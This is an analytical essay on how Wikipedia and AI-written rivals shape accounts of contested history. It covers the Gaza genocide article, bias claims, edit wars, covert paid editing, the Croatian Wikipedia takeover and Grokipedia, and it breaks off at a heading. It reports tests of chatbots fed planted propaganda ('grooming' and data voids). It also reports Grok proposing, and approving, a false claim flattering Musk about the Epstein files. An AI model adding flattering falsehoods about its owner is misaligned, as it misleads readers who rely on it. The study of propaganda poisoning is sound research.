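The Arbitration Committee, a panel that editors elect, hears serious cases about editors' behaviour. It doesn't decide what articles say, and Wikipedia's arbitration enforcement page sends content disagreements elsewhere. In 2013, when editors could not agree on how the article on Jerusalem should begin, the committee ordered a discussion and made its result binding for three years, but left the wording to the participants. Its rulings can still change an article indirectly. In January 2025 it barred eight editors from the subject of Israel and Palestine for misconduct, and when persistent editors leave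 a discussion, the consensus can shift without any new source.

### How "Gaza genocide" became a title and a first sentence

On 29 December 2023, an editor created the English Wikipedia article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". Within a week, an administrator restricted it to experienced editors. In July 2024, after about two months of discussion, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide". According to Ynet's *Amid Gaza war, Wikipedia editors conclude Israel guilty of genocide*, supporters of the new title said academics broadly agreed, and cited work by Holocaust historians, genocide scholars and legal experts. Ynet criticized the discussion as biased against Israel and dismissive of opposing views.

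The headline overstates the significance of the article's title. Wikipedia generally titles articles with the name that reliable sources commonly use, even if it seems to pass judgement, which is why it has an article called "Boston Massacre". For some time after the renaming, the opening lines of "Gaza genocide" still attributed the accusation to United Nations bodies, human rights groups and other experts. By the autumn of 2025, the opening lines no longer included that attribution, and the first sentence defined the Gaza genocide as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in the Gaza Strip" by Israel.

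The new sentence stated a disputed classification as fact in Wikipedia's voice, whereas the renaming dispute was about a name. By including the word "intentional", the sentence also took a position on what Israel's leaders meant to do, which is disputed and central to the legal definition of genocide.

Editors who supported the sentence could cite substantial authorities. In September 2025 a UN inquiry concluded that Israel's war amounted to genocide, partly on the basis of statements by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister. The International Association of Genocide Scholars, which has about 500 members, passed a resolution with the same conclusion. About 86 percent of those who voted supported it, although fewer than a third of the members voted. Amnesty International had also concluded that the war amounted to genocide.

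Israel denies committing genocide and says its aims are to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. Its foreign ministry called the UN findings "fake". Some scholars also reject the classification, and the former prime minister Ehud Olmert, who thinks Israel has committed war crimes, does not call them genocide. The International Court of Justice has not yet decided the case South Africa brought in December 2023, and probably will not before 2029. In November 2026 it found Myanmar responsible for genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had held a state liable for that crime.

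### Jimmy Wales's objection

On 28 October 2025, after further disputes, an administrator locked the article so that only administrators could edit it. Five days later Jimmy Wales, who founded Wikipedia with Larry Sanger, posted a long statement on its talk page. Some news outlets reported that Wales had locked the page himself. Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) carries a correction on that point.

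Wales argued that the article broke the neutrality policy by stating a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's voice. He proposed opening with the statement that various governments, NGOs and legal institutions "have described or rejected the characterisation of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide". He also wanted editors to report conduct and casualties separately from the legal label.

Most of the replies that Al Jazeera and The Signpost quote were hostile. One editor, Hemiauchenia, asked why the views of the UN and of human rights scholars should weigh no more than those of partisan commentators and governments. Wales answered that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the question, and that editors should document the debate without taking sides. Another editor, Cortador, pointed out that Wikipedia has never treated all voices as equal. If it did, its article on the Earth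 would describe the planet's shape as debated. The first editor to reply said that the wording came from dozens of hours of discussion. Darouet objected that Wales, by his own description, had come to them under political pressure, and that he was asking them to betray scholarship.

Wales had a good case for attribution. Some qualified scholars disagree with the classification, no court has ruled on it, and a reader of the first sentence can't tell whose finding it is. The comparison with the flat Earth doesn't answer this, since no geographers think the Earth is flat.

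His own sentence has a different fault. It would tell readers that some institutions say yes and others no, but not which ones or in what proportion, and it leaves scholars out altogether. That is close to false balance. A sentence could give both the attribution and the weight:

> A United Nations commission of inquiry, several major human rights organizations and most genocide scholars who have taken a public position conclude that Israel has committed genocide in Gaza. Israel denies it, some scholars of law and history disagree, and the International Court of Justice has not ruled.

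The word "most" would need a source of its own, and editors would no doubt argue about that too.

In December 2025 Wales set out a stricter test, saying that for Wikipedia to take a side would require "nearly unanimity within the community" (GZERO Media, 2025). The neutrality policy has no such threshold and directs editors to published sources, not to the balance of opinion among themselves.

That month a group of organizations, including the Council on American-Islamic Relations, published a letter against Wales and Sanger, who had also criticized the article as one-sided. CAIR (2025) accuses both men of ignoring a broad consensus among genocide scholars, human rights organizations and UN experts. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite 'Gaza genocide' entry* (2025) quotes the letter's warning that the same "both sides" approach could legitimize denial of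 the Armenian genocide. The warning has some force, because if a government's objection could make a classification contested, Turkey's would. But historians have had a century to study the events of 1915, and few outside Turkey now dispute that they were genocide, whereas scholars have had about three years to study Gaza, without access to most of the Israeli government's records.

In early December 2026 the article still opens with the sentence Wales objected to, but its introduction now mentions that Israel denies genocide and that some academics and countries challenge the classification, along with what it describes as a growing consensus among scholars. The Signpost's draft lists four further requests to rename the article and two attempts to have it deleted quickly, all of which failed. The Foundation's spokesperson described Wales as one of hundreds of thousands of editors expressing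 their own perspectives. He gave up his special power to ban editors in 2022 and his administrator's rights in 2023, so he had to argue for changing the sentence as any other editor would.

### Who edits

A small minority of volunteers write most of Wikipedia. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found in *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (2017) that about 1 percent of editors contributed some 77 percent of its content in its first decade. The English edition has about 40,000 accounts that make at least five edits in a month, but most of them take no part in disputes like the one over Gaza. The 500-edit requirement keeps out newcomers, including people who know the subject well. Stephen Harrison, a journalist who covers Wikipedia, wrote in 2025 that many experienced editors also avoid pages on topics such as Zionism and the Gaza war. The editors who remain have plenty of time and usually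 feel strongly about the subject.

Little is known about Wikipedia's editors as individuals. In the Wikimedia Foundation's surveys, at least about 80 percent of editors have been men, and fewer than 1 percent of those in the United States identified as Black. The surveys don't show who wrote a given article or how those people vote. A 2024 report for the World Jewish Congress complained that anonymous administrators acted without accountability. The Signpost (2024) replied that Wikipedia publicly logs every edit, discussion and administrative action, to the second. Both descriptions are accurate, since a reader can find out which account added "blockaded" and when, but not who was using it.

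### The charge of political bias

Sanger, who left Wikipedia in 2002, has accused it of left-wing bias for more than a decade. In a 2020 essay, *Wikipedia Is Badly Biased*, he compared articles on politicians and other divisive subjects. He also objected to the due weight rule, because he thinks neutrality should leave readers unable to tell which side an article favours. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*, editors have since banned him indefinitely for calling on his followers elsewhere to influence Wikipedia's content. He presents the ban as further proof of bias.

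Elon Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia". In December 2024 he urged people to stop donating to it, citing how much the Wikimedia Foundation budgets for equity and safety programmes. That budget has little bearing on what volunteers write. In October 2025 his company launched Grokipedia as a rival.

The most detailed accusation, the ADL's *Editing for Hate* (March 2025), describes a "multiyear campaign by bad-faith editors" to revise articles on Israel and its conflict with the Palestinians. The ADL identified 30 editors who, ABC 17 News reported, had together changed 10,000 articles on the subject. In one example, an editor removed references to news coverage of calls for Israel's destruction from an article on Palestinian political violence. In another, a report of sexual violence by Hamas on 7 October was removed from the main article on the group.

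The removals are worth examining, and anyone can look them up in the articles' histories. The totals are weaker evidence, because 30 people who specialize in a subject will edit thousands of articles on it whether or not they are acting in bad faith. The Washington Examiner's *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias* quotes a reply in which the Foundation said that the report's data did not support its conclusions and that the ADL had not contacted it before publishing. The historian Shira Klein, whose research the ADL cites, said that the ADL had misrepresented her findings and used faulty methods. Her co-author Jan Grabowski disagreed with her criticism.

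The ADL published a follow-up report, *Damage Done*, in October 2026. According to The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026), the ADL found that 91 percent of one banned editor's changes were still in place. That figure means little unless we know what share of an ordinary editor's changes survive, and editors can be banned for their conduct even when their text is accurate. The ADL's better point is that nobody systematically reviews an editor's work after a ban. The report also names a group of accounts that are still active, 19 of them according to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026).

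Twenty-three members of the US House of Representatives soon cited the ADL's first report in a letter to the Foundation, and Republicans on the House oversight committee cited it again when they opened an inquiry in August 2025. Because the letter and the inquiry both drew on the ADL, neither is an independent finding of bias. In October 2025 Senator Ted Cruz raised a separate complaint, that the list of source ratings favours left-leaning outlets.

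Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026) describes a campaign by the ADL, the Heritage Foundation and members of Congress to expose editors and put pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation. Tech for Palestine is no more neutral than the ADL, and Jewish Insider reported in 2024 that people in the group had coordinated Wikipedia edits. But there is other evidence of the pressure. The Forward reported in January 2025 that the Heritage Foundation planned to identify editors whose work it considered antisemitic, and that April a federal prosecutor warned that the Wikimedia Foundation's conduct might violate its tax-exempt status. If such threats drive away volunteers on one side, the articles may shift toward the other side regardless of which has the better arguments.

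### Measurements of slant

A few researchers have tried to measure bias across thousands of articles instead of collecting examples. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu studied about 28,000 articles on American politics. They counted phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more than the other's, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "estate tax" for Democrats. Early articles leaned Democratic on average. The average later moved towards the centre, mainly because newer articles leaned Republican and much less because editors had corrected the old ones.

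In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), the same researchers compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles were more slanted overall and leaned further towards the Democrats, but the difference was smaller for those that editors had revised many times.

David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), for the conservative Manhattan Institute, used a language model to rate the tone of passages that mention politicians, judges, journalists and other political names. The tone was somewhat more negative for American figures on the right than for those on the left. Rozado found no such difference for British members of parliament or American think tanks. He also found some of the same associations in a language model from OpenAI. Pretraining on Wikipedia could explain them, but so could newspapers in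 the training text.

These studies are reasonable evidence of a mild leftward slant in English Wikipedia's coverage of American politics. None of them shows that the articles are wrong, since a negative passage about a senator may be accurate and "estate tax" is the legal name of the tax. They also provide very little evidence about contested history, because counting American party phrases can't show whether an article on Gaza or on the events of 1915 follows the scholarship.

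*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, examines what happens when people who disagree write a Wikipedia article together. The researchers inferred editors' politics from whether they had worked mostly on liberal or conservative subjects, and measured article quality by Wikipedia's own ratings. Articles by politically mixed groups tended to be rated higher, and their talk pages had longer debates that focused more on content. So an article that many opposed editors have argued over may be more trustworthy than one with little dispute, unless one side has stopped editing. But the ratings reflect editors' judgments of sourcing and thoroughness, so a high rating doesn't prove that an article is neutral.

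### What the sources decide

Editors can't add what nobody has published, so historians, courts, UN inquiries and news outlets determine much of what an article can contain. If the International Court of Justice decides South Africa's case against Israel, the article on Gaza will change within hours, even if its regular editors haven't changed their minds.

Errors in reliable publications enter Wikipedia the same way. Al Jazeera, which Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable, wrote that the International Court of Justice had found enough evidence in early 2024 to show a likelihood of genocide. The court had found only that some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians under the Genocide Convention were plausible and at risk. Joan Donoghue, its president at the time, later explained that it had not decided whether the claim of genocide was plausible. An editor could repeat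 Al Jazeera's mistake with a proper citation, and it would remain until another editor noticed and corrected it.

Wikipedia's editors choose which publications count as reliable. They excluded the ADL on this conflict and accepted Al Jazeera, and those decisions partly determined the balance of views in "reliable sources". Both decisions may well have been right on the evidence. Still, the complaints of Sanger and Cruz are strongest here, because an editor can follow the due weight rule faithfully and still reproduce any slant in the source ratings.

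The ratings matter less for older events. They mostly cover newspapers, websites and campaigning organizations, whereas the best sources on the Armenian genocide are academic books and articles. Editors have a century of that scholarship to follow, which leaves them little room to choose a different classification. There is much less settled scholarship on 7 October 2023, so the editor who put "blockaded" in the first sentence could keep it there as long as nobody pursued an objection.

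## Edit wars, paid editing and takeovers

People who want to change what Wikipedia says about the past can fight over it openly, outlast the editors who disagree, pay someone to edit in secret, or take control of a whole language edition. The open fights are the easiest to notice and probably do the least lasting harm.

### Edit wars

In an edit war, editors of the same article keep reversing each other's changes. English Wikipedia forbids editors from reversing others' work on a page more than three times in 24 hours. Administrators can block editors who break this rule, or lock the page.

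Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) developed a measure of edit wars in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*. They found pairs of editors who had each reversed the other and, for each pair, took the number of edits that the less active editor had made to the article. They added up these numbers, leaving out the largest so that a quarrel between two people wouldn't count as a war, and multiplied the sum by the number of editors in all the pairs.

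Suppose four editors fight in three pairs, and the less active editors in those pairs have made 150, 40 and 3 edits. Leaving out the 150 and adding the other two gives 43, and multiplying by the number of editors, four, gives a score of 172. An editor with only three edits may well be a vandal. Administrators usually block vandals before they make many edits, so vandalism hardly affects the score.

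In January 2010 English Wikipedia had 3.2 million articles. About 12,000 of them, less than half a percent, scored above 1,000, the researchers' threshold for a disputed article, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. But most articles are short or rarely edited. An article on a famous war or massacre is likely to be among the 223,000 or so longer articles with at least 100 edits, and about one in twenty of those was disputed.

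*The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) applied much the same measure to ten language editions, also with data from 2010, and sorted the hundred most disputed articles in each by subject. Politics made up 25 percent, countries and other places 17, religion 15 and history 9. The history figure probably understates disputes about the past, many of which take place in articles on countries and politicians. "Israel", "Adolf Hitler" and "The Holocaust" were highly disputed in all three groups of languages compared. Most disputes were more local. Of the hundred articles on the English list, 67 were not on the German, French or Spanish lists.

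Editors fought an early edit war over whether to call a Baltic port Gdańsk or Danzig. They settled it in 2005 by voting to use Danzig for the years from 1308 to 1945 and Gdańsk for all other years. Edit wars prompted by news can end sooner. According to *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, one about the definition of a recession lasted from 14 to 30 July 2022. It ended after a partial lock stopped new users from editing the page and editors agreed to explain that scholars and the public use the word differently.

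### Holocaust history in Poland

A few persistent editors can slant a whole subject without much of an edit war if the people who disagree give up. In *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a small group of doing this for about a decade in English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland. They said the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated both how much Poles did to save Jews and how much Jews collaborated with the Nazis, and suggested that most Jews had supported communism.

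The same history is disputed in Poland too. In 2000 the historian Jan Gross published *Neighbors*, about the 1941 murder of the Jews of Jedwabne by their Polish neighbours. Most historians accepted its main findings, and Poland's state historical institute confirmed that Poles had committed the murders. Nationalist politicians and some writers rejected the book. After the Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, the government promoted the nationalist account, and in 2018 it passed a law penalising claims that blamed Polish society for Nazi crimes.

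Grabowski and Klein interviewed editors and read 25 articles, along with nearly 300 of the pages behind them where editors argue, compare versions and file complaints. Slanting of this kind takes patience and a good knowledge of the rules. An editor can cite a marginal author, dispute the reliability of a leading historian and keep the argument going until the other side gets tired, and each step looks like normal editing. Slanting is easier on pages that few people read. The article on the Holocaust had nearly 270,000 views a month, while the one on Poles who rescued Jews had at most 1,700.

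The worst known error in this field lasted about 15 years. Until October 2019, a Wikipedia article stated as fact that the Germans had run an extermination camp in Warsaw, where they gassed some 200,000 people, most of them Poles. The Germans did run a concentration camp in Warsaw, but it was not an extermination camp with gas chambers. The claim had a published source, a book by a Polish judge, so it appeared to meet Wikipedia's verifiability rule. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz exposed the hoax in October 2019.

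Scholars disagreed about the study. Nathan TeBlunthuis, reviewing it in a research newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023), accepted that English Wikipedia had presented systematically misleading information about the Holocaust. Piotr Konieczny, who co-writes the newsletter, is one of the editors the study accuses. In *Fake news, an internet troll, and a conspiracy theory*, Konieczny (2025) grants that Wikipedia's coverage of the Holocaust contains errors, but sees no convincing evidence that most are intentional or the work of the people named. He adds that the accusations repeat the story of a former editor banned from all Wikimedia projects for unethical behaviour.

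Konieczny has an obvious interest in the matter, but he has a point about intent. An edit history records what people wrote, and readers have to infer their motives. A false sentence misleads someone who gets the article through an assistant whether or not the writer meant well.

The Arbitration Committee opened a case in response to the study and ruled in May 2023. According to JTA's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute*, it barred three editors from the subject. Two had been accused of slanting articles towards the nationalist view. The third had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. The committee also made it harder to restore a fringe source after someone had removed it from an article. It took no position on the history, so the ruling does not support Konieczny's claim that the community largely dismissed the accusations during the investigation.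 Klein summed up the ruling's message as "There's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it", and said that Wikipedia should consult professional historians.

In its January 2025 ruling on Israel and Palestine, as in its ruling on Poland, the committee dealt only with editors' conduct and left the articles as they were. It barred eight editors, who came from both sides of the conflict. It also created a penalty that limits edits about the conflict to a third of an editor's contributions. This restrains people who edit little else, without anyone having to decide whose account of the past is right.

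### Paid covert editing

Wikipedia allows paid editing only if the editor discloses who is paying. A client who wants a more favorable article without that disclosure can go to a public relations firm, which can hire someone else to edit through accounts that look like those of ordinary volunteers. When one person or group secretly runs several accounts, Wikipedians call the accounts sockpuppets.

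In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that Portland Communications had arranged Wikipedia edits for Qatar and other clients. Six former employees who had done some of this work described it to the reporters. Portland had been caught editing Wikipedia before, so it used a middleman. "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught", one former employee said. Before the 2022 football World Cup, the edits added caveats to negative press about Qatar or buried it under more favourable material. They also obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case that involved Qatari businessmen. Portland and Qatar did not respond to the Bureau.

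The Bureau traced edits to a network of 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia had already banned on suspicion of paid editing. Some of them had worked on the article about AGRA, a farming initiative in Africa that the Gates Foundation supports. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* gives the details. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group, and Timothy Wise, one of the researchers whose work the accounts removed, has written for it. However, anyone can check the edits in the page's history.

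In 2020 and 2021 the accounts deleted a whole section of evaluations and critiques. They also removed a reference to a 2020 paper in which Wise reported that AGRA had missed its goals for hunger, farm productivity and incomes. AGRA told the Bureau that it had hired Portland but knew nothing of the subcontractor. The accounts had already been banned, but the research stayed out of the article until editors restored it after the Bureau published its findings, about five years after the first deletions. In July 2021 an editor whom the Bureau did not link to the network deleted another long passage of criticism from the same article, and suspicious volunteers restored it that day.

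In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post saying the investigation had exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* called this "a complete distortion" of a report that had shown how difficult paid editing is. The Bureau is right that it is hard to add a falsehood to Wikipedia, but the AGRA case suggests that removing something true is easier, because readers don't notice that a paragraph is gone if they never saw it.

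Outsiders often cannot tell whether an editor is being paid. A piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) traces one account's edits to the articles about Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network. The piece appears on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that engages in advocacy. In June 2024 the account removed a "state media" label, arguing that partial funding by Qatar did not justify it. In September 2025 it reversed an editor who wanted to call the network "essentially state media". These edits suit Qatar, but someone who sincerely thought the label was inaccurate would have made the same ones.

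### The takeover of Croatian Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has hundreds of administrators who can resist a biased group, but on a smaller edition the group's members can become the administrators. Such a group controlled Croatian Wikipedia from about 2011 to 2020. This is the best-documented case of capture, in which a group gains control of a source's decisions and uses that control for its own ends.

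*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a study by Zarine Kharazian and others, describes how a few editors took over and filled the edition with narratives common on the Croatian far right. The article on Jasenovac, for example, called it a collection and labour camp, although Croatia's fascist wartime government murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and others there. The editors banned people who disagreed. According to a summary quoted in The Signpost, they also ran fake accounts to create "the appearance of grassroots support" for their policies.

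Croatian newspapers wrote about the edition's bias in 2013, and the education minister told students not to use it. The bias continued for another seven years because each language edition governs itself. The administrators could block the people who might have voted them out, and editors of other editions had no say in Croatian articles.

In November 2020, after a formal discussion open to editors from all Wikimedia projects, the community banned the group's leader, known as Kubura, from every project. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes a participant who said that Kubura had an "army of socks". In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an outside expert, who stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment. The expert found "systemic, deeply-rooted bias and disinformation".

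Serbian Wikipedia is about as old and as large as Croatian Wikipedia, and nationalists tried to gain influence there too, but they failed to take it over. To find out why, Kharazian and the other researchers interviewed 15 people from the two editions and the wider Wikimedia movement. *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, the Community Data Science Collective's summary of its own research, attributes the difference to how valuable each edition looked as a target, how easily newcomers could become administrators, and whether the edition relied on formal rules or personal ties. Croatian Wikipedia relied on personal ties, which gave nationalists the opportunity to take over. Because this explains a single takeover after the fact, nobody knows how well it would predict another.

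Language models were already learning from Wikipedia while the group was in charge. In 2018 Google released a version of BERT, a model that analyses text, for about a hundred languages. It learned Croatian entirely from Wikipedia.

### Pressure from governments

A government that dislikes an article can also take legal action against its editors. In February 2025 police in the Indian state of Maharashtra demanded that the Wikimedia Foundation remove passages about Sambhaji, a 17th-century Maratha king. A popular film about Sambhaji had just come out, and the state's chief minister objected to what Wikipedia said. The police then opened a criminal case against several editors, who could have gone to prison.

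In August 2025, the US House oversight committee asked the Foundation about bias and requested records that could identify editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined, including names, internet addresses and activity logs. The Signpost (2025) printed part of the committee's letter. The Foundation said it welcomed the chance to respond. Editors who rely on a pseudonym for safety may stop editing if a legislature can demand their names.

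Editors also worry about covert editing by governments. For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed 13 experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war between Russia and Ukraine. The editors had not seen clear evidence of a state-run operation, but they had spent a lot of time repairing disruptive edits by supporters of both countries.

### Whether assistants repeat planted falsehoods

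A propagandist can also publish false stories outside Wikipedia, hoping that an assistant will find them or a model will learn from them. Russian contractors have planned imitation encyclopedias. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news and rates news sites, reported that planting false stories in this way was working, and called the tactic "grooming". It said that when it asked popular chatbots about false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, they repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers.

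*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and for including in its count answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. On 22 April 2025, they ran their own test from Manchester and Bern, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Gemini had the highest share, at 13.5 percent.

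The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions. Of these questions, 14 came from NewsGuard's report and 20 were written by the researchers to match very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations. The researchers therefore blame data voids, which are topics with so few good sources that chatbots easily find and use poor ones.

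Only 4 of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports". The researchers did not count these answers as supporting disinformation, although they are a clear case of false balance.

The two explanations, grooming and data voids, are less opposed than the study suggests. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. But a sensible propagandist would choose subjects that nobody else has written about, which would produce the same results, and the researchers acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their test also counted links, which come from retrieval, so it can't show whether any model had learned a false claim in pretraining.

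A newer test supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

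NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than a first page of search results did. The AI summaries above the results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. Google disagreed with the method. It said such questions are rare and many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

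Some failures were partial. Meta AI repeated a story, falsely attributed to a French magazine, about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

NPR and the earlier researchers asked about different stories and defined failure differently, so the rise in the failure rate from 5 percent in 2025 to about a quarter in 2026 doesn't mean that chatbots got worse. NPR required a debunking to begin with a correct answer or a direct challenge, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion, and it counted a muddled answer as a failure. The earlier researchers counted as failures only answers that confirmed a false claim.

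NPR describes two other studies that matter more for history. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A study in Nature found that language models described China's government and leaders more favourably when the question was in Chinese, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. A state that controls its newspapers does not need to plant stories in secret to influence these models, because its ordinary output already makes up much of the text in its language.

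Neither chatbot test asked about history, and fact-checkers had already examined all of NPR's stories. For a little-known massacre, the only pages online may come from descendants of one side or from a government, and fact-checkers may never have examined them. The false story of gas chambers in Warsaw went unchecked in this way for 15 years.

### Public records of edits

Wikipedia is open to manipulation because anyone can edit it, but it keeps a public record of every edit, which investigators can use to find manipulation. Grabowski and Klein worked from that record, as did the Bureau. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, recommends that journalists look for leads in Wikipedia's own public investigations of suspicious accounts.

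The record is of little use until somebody reads it and can act on it. The Bureau could see what the 26 accounts had deleted, but former employees explained what Portland had been doing for Qatar. In Croatia, people knew about the problem for years before anyone with enough power dealt with it.

An assistant usually passes on an article's text without its edit history. Someone who asked about AGRA in 2023 could have received a summary of the article that lacked the criticism, without any sign that someone had removed it. An assistant that looks up the article now gets the version restored in 2026. But if large models pick up such edits, as the small models in the animal-welfare experiment seemed to, a model trained on the earlier text may still be influenced by it until the developer trains a replacement.

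## Encyclopedias run by companies and states

A company or government that dislikes Wikipedia's account of an event can publish its own version without persuading its editors. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change the encyclopedia, provided they credit the source and publish the result under the same terms. Two large projects, Grokipedia from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Russian encyclopedia Ruwiki, began this way. Both left much of Wikipedia's text nearly intact and made their main changes on politically sensitive subjects.

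### How Grok writes Grokipedia

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, all written by its language model, Grok. Musk said programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, adding, changing and deleting text, according to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. By August 2026 the site's front page gave a total of more than 6 million articles.

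Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared nearly all of the first version of Grokipedia with English Wikipedia. Software turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how closely it matched the Wikipedia article on the same subject, with 1 as a perfect match. The 56 percent of articles with a notice crediting Wikipedia scored 0.90 on average. The others averaged 0.77, although some of them also copied Wikipedia word for word, including a typing error in the article on an Indian power station.

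Grok rewrote articles on controversial subjects most. Articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics scored 0.73, against 0.82 for the rest. Of the articles on that list, 93 percent had no notice crediting Wikipedia, compared with 44 percent of all articles. In a random sample, most articles on history, war and politics also lacked the notice, while most on biology, technology and sport had it. The researchers warn that their method can overlook single-word changes, which can matter in a historical dispute. Changing "genocide" to "relocation" in an opening sentence, for example, would barely move the score.

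### Corrections and the 2026 freeze

At launch, readers couldn't edit Grokipedia. A few weeks later, xAI added a way to suggest edits. According to The Verge, a reader highlights a passage, fills in a form explaining the change and can add sources. Grok decides whether to accept the suggestion and makes the edit itself. In the first months, Grok decided on half of all suggestions within about three minutes.

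Grok soon became the main source of suggestions as well. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was making more than three-quarters of them, and that it accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 percent of those from people. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to the article on Musk that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch of the files that the US government had released the day before mentioned him several times.

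In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 articles with suggested edits and found that Grokipedia had made no decisions on suggestions after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Readers had tried unsuccessfully to add the stock market launch of SpaceX, another Musk company, to its article. Israel recognized the Armenian genocide in June, so an assistant that relied on Grokipedia that summer would probably have missed it.

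The log of earlier decisions had also become unreliable. Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, which broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to. The log then showed many accepted edits as rejected. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, it listed nine of ten accepted edits as rejected, although the text appeared to include them.

Grok resumed checking articles and handling suggestions in late September, as CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported. In November, Adair still found many articles out of date.

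### Musk's case for Grokipedia

Musk mainly objects to Wikipedia's sources. Its editors treat established news organizations as reliable, which in his view makes the encyclopedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda". He promised that Grokipedia would contain "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". The day after the launch, he wrote that it "will exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy" (quoted in Tuquero, 2025).

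The argument about sources deserves a serious answer, as does Sanger and Cruz's similar complaint about Wikipedia's source ratings. A language model can also read far more than a volunteer. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, and that 19 of its 100 most cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. While the system worked, a newcomer could get a correction accepted in minutes, without 500 earlier edits or a month of discussion.

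Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, credits Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacks and with balancing some articles. Wikipedia's article about him, for instance, contains no criticism of his work. But he found no errors in that 700-word article and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him. A second Grokipedia article merges his career with that of a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Tuquero, who writes for PolitiFact, found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, it was often misleading or unsupported.

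Historians had similar complaints. Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, told the Guardian in November 2025 that the article about him contained false statements about his career. He also said the article on Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, repeated lies Speer had told about himself. Speer's memoirs are easy to find and quote, so a model that collects sources without weighing them could easily repeat his version.

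### Counts of low-rated sources

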